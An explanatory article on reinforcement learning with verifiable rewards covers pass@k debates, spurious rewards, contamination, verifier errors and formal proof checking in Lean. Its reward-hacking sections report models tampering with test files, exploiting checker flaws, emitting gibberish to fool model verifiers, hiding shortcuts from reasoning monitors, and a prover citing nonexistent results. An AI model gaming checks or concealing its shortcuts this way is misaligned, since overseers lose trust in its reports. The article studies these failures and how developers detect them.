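R1 is now well behind the leading models. It could not run code or search the web while it worked, and DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each check took too long. Lambert lists about two dozen other reasoning models from 2025, some with around a trillion parameters and some trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps with software tools. The leading products of 2026 all use tools this way. Their makers publish much less about training than DeepSeek did, so most public research on the effects of RLVR uses small open models.

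### Does it teach anything new?

RLVR clearly makes a model right more often at the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before. They usually test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%, so pass@256 is a rough measure of which problems the model can solve at all.

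Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a *base model* (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 10% of the time. The trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from practically 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In all three, the trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained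 version did.

With 128 attempts, a model will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to check the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest ones, and for 24 of those at least one solution was valid throughout. The pattern also held in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

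Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model would write the trained model's solutions itself, and found that it was quite likely to. This evidence is thin because it comes from two AIME problems. They concluded that current RLVR mainly makes a model faster at finding solutions it could already produce. *Distillation*, which fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what the model could solve. They acknowledge that better exploration, or tasks with many rounds of interaction, might change the result for RLVR.

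Chen and colleagues accept the numbers but dispute their interpretation. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so lower its chances on other problems. In their run, passes 5 to 20 over the problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A falling total can hide real gains, because some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, though more solvable ones were lost. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance for GRPO, which lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4%.

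When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. With GRPO as described above, the model would learn nothing from such problems. But if a wrong answer scores −1 and the software doesn't subtract the group's average, training on eight failures still makes those answers less likely, and the model may find a better one.

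Cai and colleagues got a larger improvement by also training the model on a stronger model's solutions. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned it on solutions to just 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then applied ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models', whereas GRPO alone left it 0.5 points below. This result supports Yue and colleagues as much as it contradicts them, because the new ideas came from the stronger model.

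The model's earlier training seems to matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The usual narrowing appeared when the model was first fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to rule out narrowing, though, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests sometimes needed hundreds to catch up.

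Some of the evidence on the sceptical side is also weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training. The test had 30 problems, so the drop was one problem.

### Where the gain comes from

More recently, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on mathematics and physics. It divides each gain in pass@1 into *finishing* (giving an answer before the length limit), *reliability* (being right once finished) and *reach* (solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse).

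With tight length limits, finishing made up 82% of the change. The training had mostly taught models to fit their reasoning into the space available. On one group of problems, the trained models scored 0.68 under a tight limit and the starting models scored 0.44, but the starting models reached 0.80 with a much longer limit. Where the starting model already had enough room, training mostly improved reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points, even for ProRL v2, a model from a line of work on much longer training, which had been reported to expand the set of solvable problems. Yang also resampled or read 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of these wins held up.

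All 20 models were trained from models that had already learned long reasoning, mostly by distillation, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. Yang's main physics set also excluded problems that an 8-billion-parameter model from a separate experiment never solved. This limits how large reach could be, although a check on 671 unfiltered problems addressed this issue.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined how individual word choices contribute to the gain. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's next word wherever the two models' top-ranked words differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base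 model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough alone to raise accuracy to 13.2%.

The trained model had learned which choices to make at a few important points. Simply exaggerating the base model's own preferences gave no consistent gain on AIME, and inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule didn't reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions. Combined, the base and trained models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model alone, so much of the accuracy gain doesn't require the loss of variety.

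Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. If the model occasionally produces full solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but can't combine them, training may teach it to do so. If it lacks the skills, it has to acquire them some other way first. Qu has tested this only on artificial tasks with three small models, but the argument would explain why careful experiments disagree.

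For small open models trained in the standard way on mathematics, most of the gain seems to be greater reliability on problems they could already sometimes solve. This still helps users, who normally ask once and have no answer key for picking the one correct solution out of 256. The results don't show that the much larger leading systems are limited in the same way, because none of these studies tested them.

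### Random rewards and memorised tests

Much of this research uses Qwen models, which turned out to improve under rewards that should teach them nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

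| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct ones. The same method mostly failed on models from other families, such as Meta's Llama and the open OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

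Random rewards can change a model because the clipping in GRPO is biased, according to the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*. Once a word has become more than 1.2 times as likely as it was, GRPO ignores rewards that would raise its probability further and counts only those that would lower it. Once the word is less than 0.8 times as likely, GRPO counts only rewards that would raise its probability. These corrections roughly balance for a word that starts at 50%. But a word that starts at 85% can never become 1.2 times as likely, because that would be 102%, so only the upward correction applies. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

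Qwen2.5-Math tends to write Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were meaningless. Random rewards can't improve a model in this way if it has no similarly helpful habit to strengthen.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected a simpler cause, that Qwen had seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. A related Qwen model, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question (how many such n make 2^24 a perfect nth power) and gave the correct answer, 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B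 completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set.

This is *contamination*, in which test problems have leaked into the training text. Wu and colleagues avoided it by training the model on new arithmetic problems generated with random numbers. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. This looks like the case Qu describes of a model learning to combine skills it already has, since the model was already good at single steps of arithmetic.

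Memorisation probably accounts for much of the gain from random rewards, but perhaps not all of it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments with random rewards on training problems absent from Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and concludes that clipping mainly affects how varied the model's output is. The model could still have memorised the test problems, though. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a contest held after the models' training data ended, also point towards memorisation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

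Part of the apparent gain also came from underestimating the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several studies, including this one, used baselines that were too low. Wu and colleagues found the same problem when the base model was tested with Qwen's chat format, which it had never learned to use. It scored much higher without the format, and much of the supposed improvement came from getting used to it.

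Contamination could also distort the dispute about new abilities, because a base model that has memorised an answer will seem able to solve the problem. Yue and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models and included MATH-500 and AIME 2024 among their tests. But their base models also overtook the trained ones on Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of memorisation. Qwen2.5-7B could complete only one of Minerva's 272 problems when given the first 60% of each.

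## Checking final answers and computer programs

The checker that scores answers in RLVR is ordinary software with bugs of its own. It can withhold the reward from a right answer (a *false rejection*) or give it to a wrong one (a *false acceptance*). Researchers use the same checkers to grade finished models, so these mistakes also affect published test scores.

### Matching a final answer

Checking a final answer takes three steps. The software first extracts the answer from the model's text, usually by looking for a box or a phrase such as "The answer is". It then *normalizes* the answer (puts it into a standard form), for example by deleting spaces and a final full stop. Lastly, it compares the result with the stored answer, either character by character, as numbers within a small tolerance, or with algebra software that checks whether two expressions are equal.

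Suppose the stored answer is 1/2, and three solutions end with 1/2, 0.5 and 50%. A checker that compares characters accepts only the first. If it converts everything to decimals, it also accepts 0.5. Whether it accepts 50% depends on how it handles the percent sign. Dividing by 100 gives 0.5, which passes, but deleting the sign, which makes sense for questions like "What percentage of the class passed?", gives 50, which fails. Units cause the same problem. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a checker treats as equal only if it has a rule for converting one into the other.

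Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used checkers by rewriting known answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. Any rejection is therefore the checker's mistake, and nobody has to judge the cases by hand. The best checker accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst accepted 53.8%. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they gave different verdicts on about half of the rewrites. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so most of them should be easy to fix. Real models don't add stray spaces as often as Xin did, so the percentages don't measure how many right answers are rejected during training. But because checkers can differ this much, accuracy figures from two papers may not be comparable unless both papers name the checker and its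 settings.

One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, which is reasonable for a rounded decimal but not for a whole number. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, but accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards. For example, it accepts 16,385 for a counting problem whose answer is 16,384, and off-by-one mistakes are very common in counting problems.

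But checkers that rely on fixed rules seldom make this kind of mistake. Huang and colleagues tested three common ones on solutions from a reasoning model. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, which had closely matched those of human judges. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were right, but the rules also rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest of the four problem sets. False rejections were more common for stronger models, partly because these models solve problems with complicated answers that can be written in many ways.

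### Using a language model as the verifier

Developers can instead give a language model the stored answer and the new one, and ask whether they match. Such a verifier can work out that 180 minutes is 3 hours without a special rule, but it is much more likely than a rule-based checker to accept a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, including one by X.-Q. Cai, Wang and colleagues that used MATH-500. In that study, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

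These rates vary a lot between models. In a different test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

Huang and colleagues got better results by combining the two methods. In their hybrid verifier, rules check every answer, and a small language model rechecks only those the rules reject. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, against 55.0% with rules alone, but training took about 26% longer.

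A model-based verifier can also accept text that isn't an answer. Zhao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi survey, found that a language model may approve a response that is just a colon. Llama-3-70B wrongly approved such symbols and stock openings 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time.

Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easier to fool than verifiers that give only a verdict. This is a little surprising, since writing out reasoning usually makes a model more accurate. They suggest that misleading text can steer the written reasoning, so a verifier that writes none is harder to mislead this way.

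### What tests can show about a program

The tests that a checker runs on a program are called *unit tests*. Lambert's example is a program that finds the nth Fibonacci number. In the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...), each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Three tests check that the program returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1, and 55 for input 10.

A program that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for everything else passes all three tests. Lambert's sample solution is correct and also passes, but the tests don't detect that it calculates the same values over and over. For input 100, it would make about 10²¹ calls to itself, which would take some 36,000 years at a billion calls a second.

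If a program fails a correct test, it gives the wrong output for at least one input. Passing gives information only about the inputs tested. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which is too many to test.

Adding more tests is one way to find out how many wrong programs the original tests accept. J. Liu and colleagues did this in 2023 for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. With 80 times as many tests, the measured success rates of some models fell by as much as 28.9%. C. Zhang did something similar in 2026 with MBPP, another benchmark of short Python problems. The original tests had accepted 15.3% of the programs that the larger set rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so a stricter set of tests can also reject correct programs.

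Tests for larger programs have gaps too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models repair reported bugs in real software projects. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 audit in which Rajan ran an automated attacker that searched for wrong repairs that would pass the tests. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. These percentages count the tasks for which a deliberate search found a gap, and an ordinary wrong repair may be much less likely to pass.

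Asking a language model to write the missing tests is risky. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote for this purpose were defective and rejected the known correct repair. A procedure that first tried each change in an isolated copy of the software worked better, fixing 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60.

### Why errors matter more on hard problems

A verifier's error rates alone don't tell a user how far to trust the answers it accepts. That also depends on how many of the answers were right to begin with. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If a share $p$ of all answers is right, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

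$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

For 10,000 answers, this works out as follows.

| Share of answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, wrong answers outnumber right ones by 99 to 1, so even if the verifier passes only a small share of the wrong answers, they can far outnumber the right answers that pass.

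On hard problems, reducing false acceptances therefore helps much more than reducing false rejections. If the verifier in the last row accepted every right answer instead of 95% of them, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it instead accepted 0.5% of wrong answers rather than 5%, that share would rise to 66%. This is a good argument for strict rules, despite the right answers they reject. With the error rates that X.-Q. Cai and colleagues measured for their language model, only about 2.5% of accepted answers in the last row would be right.

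The calculation also assumes that the error rates stay the same on hard problems, which is probably too optimistic. Y. Zhou and colleagues, also covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, studied a verifier that works without a stored answer. It rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%.

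Training can tolerate verifier errors that would be disastrous for a user, as long as they are random. With the verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a right answer earns 0.95 points on average and a wrong one 0.05, however hard the problem is. Over many attempts, training therefore still favours right answers. Lv and colleagues tested this by reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions in a training run. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When they reversed half of the rewards, right and wrong answers earned the same on average and the model learned nothing.

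A Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so not all models are this tolerant. The tolerance may also be smaller than it looks, because 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that compares final answers can also reward bad reasoning, even when it works as designed. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method wrongly turns 15/54 into 1/4.

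Helff and colleagues, in a 2026 study that Gupta and Joshi survey, found that some models passed a checker for logic puzzles without solving the puzzles. Each puzzle gives examples that do or don't belong to a group, and the model has to find a general rule that separates them. The checker tested only whether the model's answer put each example on the correct side, so it accepted answers that just listed which examples belonged. One model gave such answers on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

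The list doesn't work on new examples, so a stricter check can expose it. Helff and colleagues used a check that also requires the answer to work on an equivalent version of the puzzle. In training with this check, the reward stayed close to the model's real performance. Mathematics problems seldom allow such a neat test, and some developers grade each step of a solution instead.

### Reward hacking on checkable tasks

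People often say that verifiable rewards end reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi attribute a version of this claim to a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, who argue that a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. Lambert also writes that models are "robust to over-optimization in these domains".

Without a reward model, no learned scorer can overrate long or flattering replies, but the verifier can still make errors. Training makes the model more likely to give any wrong answer the verifier accepts, just as it does with right answers. If the verifier only checks whether code compiles, for example, the model can't get credit for code that fails to compile, but it can for code that compiles and does the wrong thing.

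Exploits on checkable tasks are often crude. A program may contain the tests' expected outputs instead of a method for calculating them. A model with access to the test files may rewrite them. R. Wu and Tang gave Phi-4-mini, a small model, this access while training it on programming problems. By the end of training, it was tampering with the evaluation in 99.9% of its attempts and actually solving 1.2% of the problems.

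Whether a model learns to exploit a flaw depends on how easily it can find and repeat the trick. Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in a checker for arithmetic tasks. One version accepted any answer containing the word "python". A model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct checker. Another version accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", and accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. But when a trick worked only half the time, the model didn't learn it.

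If a model never produces an answer that exploits a flaw in the tests, training can't reinforce such answers. This may be why loose tests sometimes do little harm. When C. Zhang trained a model against the original MBPP tests, incorrect programs that passed inflated its training reward, but they didn't become more common over 800 steps, and the model's accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

#### How developers notice it

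As with over-optimization in RLHF, developers need a second measurement that plays no part in training. Huang and colleagues trained a model with rewards that came partly from a small language model they had trained as a verifier. At regular intervals, they also had GPT-4o grade the model's solutions to 1,000 training questions. At about step 450 the reward jumped, but GPT-4o's grades did not rise and later fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish.

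Before the model's training began, this verifier was more accurate on a fixed set of answers than the version without special training. Yet the model never managed to exploit that other version in the same experiment. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is thus a poor guide to how well it will resist a model that is learning to exploit it.

Another method is to read the model's written reasoning, where plans to cheat often appear openly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second language model read the reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote while working on programming tasks. This could be far more effective than monitoring only o3-mini's actions and final output, even when the second model was GPT-4o, which is weaker than o3-mini.

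*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model was also penalized for mentioning them. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

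Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Solution features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common, so the model was probably taking more shortcuts while mentioning them less. This was a small, non-product run. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading the reasoning would have caught many of them. But anyone who only counted the mentions would have concluded that hacking was becoming less common. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

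#### What reduces it

The most direct remedy is to repair the checker. In a 2026 benchmark of models that use software tools, Thaman tightened the graders, and the rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved. For final answers, Huang and colleagues recommend using rules where they accept nearly all right answers, and a hybrid of rules and a model verifier elsewhere. They prefer a model verifier that gives only a verdict. When they trained a model against one such verifier, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training.

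Developers also need to check the example solutions they train a model on before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on solutions of which only 1.2% contained hacking, meaning that they earned a reward without doing the task. Two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the hacking solutions prevented this.

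Using a correct checker only occasionally has limited benefit. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, models that would have stalled did recover, but more slowly. To prevent a complete collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the words that triggered the flaw.

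## Checking mathematical proofs by computer

Proof assistants are programs that check the steps of a proof, which an answer key or a set of tests can't do. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is a claim about infinitely many numbers, so a program that tested the first trillion cases would still have infinitely many left. Of the many proof assistants, the most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

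### What Lean checks

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof. In words, adding a natural number to itself always gives an even number.

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  refine ⟨n, ?_⟩
  omega
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the *statement* that for every natural number $n$, there is a $k$ such that $n + n = 2k$. The proof comes after the word `by`. Its first line sets $k$ to $n$, which leaves $n + n = 2n$ to prove. The next line runs `omega`, a *tactic*, or small program that writes part of a proof. `omega` handles simple arithmetic.

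Tactics can be long and complicated, and some have bugs. This seldom matters, because a much smaller program, Lean's *kernel*, does the final check on whatever a tactic produces. The kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules or if the result differs from the statement being proved. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, call this a natural fit for AI, since a user who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the person or program that wrote the proof.

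An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025), an introduction to Lean for programmers, uses `sorry` this way on the statement 2 = 2. But Lean records each `sorry` as an assumption, and as *Introduction to Lean* explains, anyone can find it with the command `#print axioms`, which lists the assumptions a theorem depends on.

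Proofs can also use earlier results. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Even so, formal proofs are longer than ordinary ones. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a four-line proof became 40 lines of Lean. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of combined work.

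*Autoformalization*, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language by AI, has made formalizing proofs much faster. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. still needed people to step in whenever its AI got stuck on the prime number theorem. A year later, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

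### How an AI prover works

In an AI prover, a model proposes a step or a whole proof, and Lean checks it. If the check fails, the model gets the error message or the list of unproved goals and tries again. During training, developers also reinforce the attempts that Lean's kernel accepts, so the kernel does the job of the answer checker in RLVR.

Formal proofs make many more tasks checkable. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved problems, points out that most open problems call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a short program could test, such as a pair of factors. A program can check such a proof if it is written formally. A conjecture that turns out to be false is still usable as a task, because the model can prove its negation.

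#### AlphaProof and Aristotle

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, combines a neural network with a search. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, the network first learned to imitate human proof steps from libraries such as Mathlib. For an unfinished proof, it suggests next steps, called tactics, and estimates how hard the remaining goals are. The search tries these tactics and builds a tree of possible proofs. Some tactics split one goal into several. A proof by induction, for example, needs both a starting case and a step from each number to the next. The search then works on whichever goal looks hardest, because the proof can't be finished until that goal is proved.

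Too few human-written formal proofs existed to train AlphaProof, so DeepMind used autoformalization to translate a large number of problems from ordinary language into Lean. Mistranslations did little harm, because even a mistranslated problem is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or refute. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the test by practising on variations of each problem.

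At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in total.

Aristotle comes from Harmonic, a company that wants to build chatbots that don't make things up. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems by solving five of the six. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle as a proof search combined with a system that reasons in ordinary language. The second system drafts an argument, breaks it into smaller claims, and writes them in Lean for the search to prove. This helps because a step-by-step search is better at filling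 short gaps than at finding the idea behind a long proof.

Competition problems no longer distinguish the leading systems. Two of them, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for university students. *Eureka* (2026), a free service built on an open model, solves past Putnam problems for an average of $0.17 each, counting failed attempts. Checking proofs in Lean takes only 9% of Eureka's running time, and the model's writing takes most of the rest. Research papers have been harder. *LeanMarathon* (2026) used a team of AI agents to formalize seven theorems from two recent papers, and reports that Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

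### A simple loop on open problems

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tried formal provers on unsolved problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators left more than a thousand open questions, and 353 of them already had Lean statements. The researchers' best agent, built at Google DeepMind, solved nine of these 353, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting the money spent on the 344 problems the agent failed to solve.

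Google's Gemini model also translated 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into formal statements. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence, which is an easy way to catch bad translations. The agent proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers confirmed were correctly translated and new.

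The best agent used several copies of Gemini to edit unfinished proofs, in which some steps were still marked `sorry`. The copies could call AlphaProof to fill small gaps. Lean only accepts or rejects a whole proof, so it can't show which of two failed attempts came closer. The researchers therefore had a cheaper model compare the unfinished proofs and rate them, much as chess players are rated, and the agent concentrated on the most promising ones.

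The researchers then tested a basic agent, without ratings, a shared pool of attempts or AlphaProof, on the nine problems that the elaborate agent had solved. In each of 100 independent attempts per problem, Gemini wrote Lean code, read the error messages and tried again. The basic agent solved all nine. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems but cost about twice as much on the others. If anything, the test favored the elaborate agent, because the researchers used only problems it had solved and never ran the basic agent on the remaining 344.

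Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. So a strong general model that could read Lean's error messages seems to have mattered most. In 2024, by contrast, the best results came from a system trained specially to write Lean. *OEIS Open* (2026) has since turned the 492 conjectures into a benchmark for simple agents of this kind, normally with a spending limit of $50 per conjecture.

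The failed attempts show why the kernel is useful. The agent often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved claim that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when its instructions told it not to. In other attempts, it relied on "established results" from the literature that did not exist. An expert might need hours to notice either flaw in an ordinary written proof. In Lean, both left a `sorry` in the file, so neither could pass as a finished proof.

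If a less strict verifier wrongly accepted 5% of false proofs, and the agent submitted one false proof for each of the 344 problems it couldn't solve, about 17 false proofs would pass, compared with nine real ones.

### What "checked in Lean" should mean

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Many came with Lean code. The Lean community already knew how to read such claims, but most mathematicians didn't, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives them a procedure. It consists of four questions:

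1. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

#### The statement

The first question needs a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that amounts to this:

```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
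```

In words, if $n$ is at least 3, then $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. This is false in Lean, even though it sounds right, because Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include 0. For example, $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ and $0^3 + 5^3 = 5^3$. The correct version also requires $a$ and $b$ to be greater than 0.

Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, because a statement can be well-formed without being true. The false version has no valid proof, but an AI could easily prove its negation, and a careless company could then mistakenly announce that Lean had confirmed a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

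This mistake is easy to spot in one line, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it.

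A computer-checked proof is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. In the classification of finite simple groups, for example, if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But the proof is poor evidence against mistakes that make a theorem easier. If the list included an extra group, the theorem would still be provable, because it requires only that every finite simple group be on the list.

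Of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's release, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. The main result may still be correct, but readers have to judge it like any other written proof.

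OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking catches such errors, because most of the 722 papers had no Lean code, and three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in five.

#### The code

Compiling the code can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine Anthropic then lent, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone compiling AI-written code should do so in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because compiling a Lean file can run other programs.

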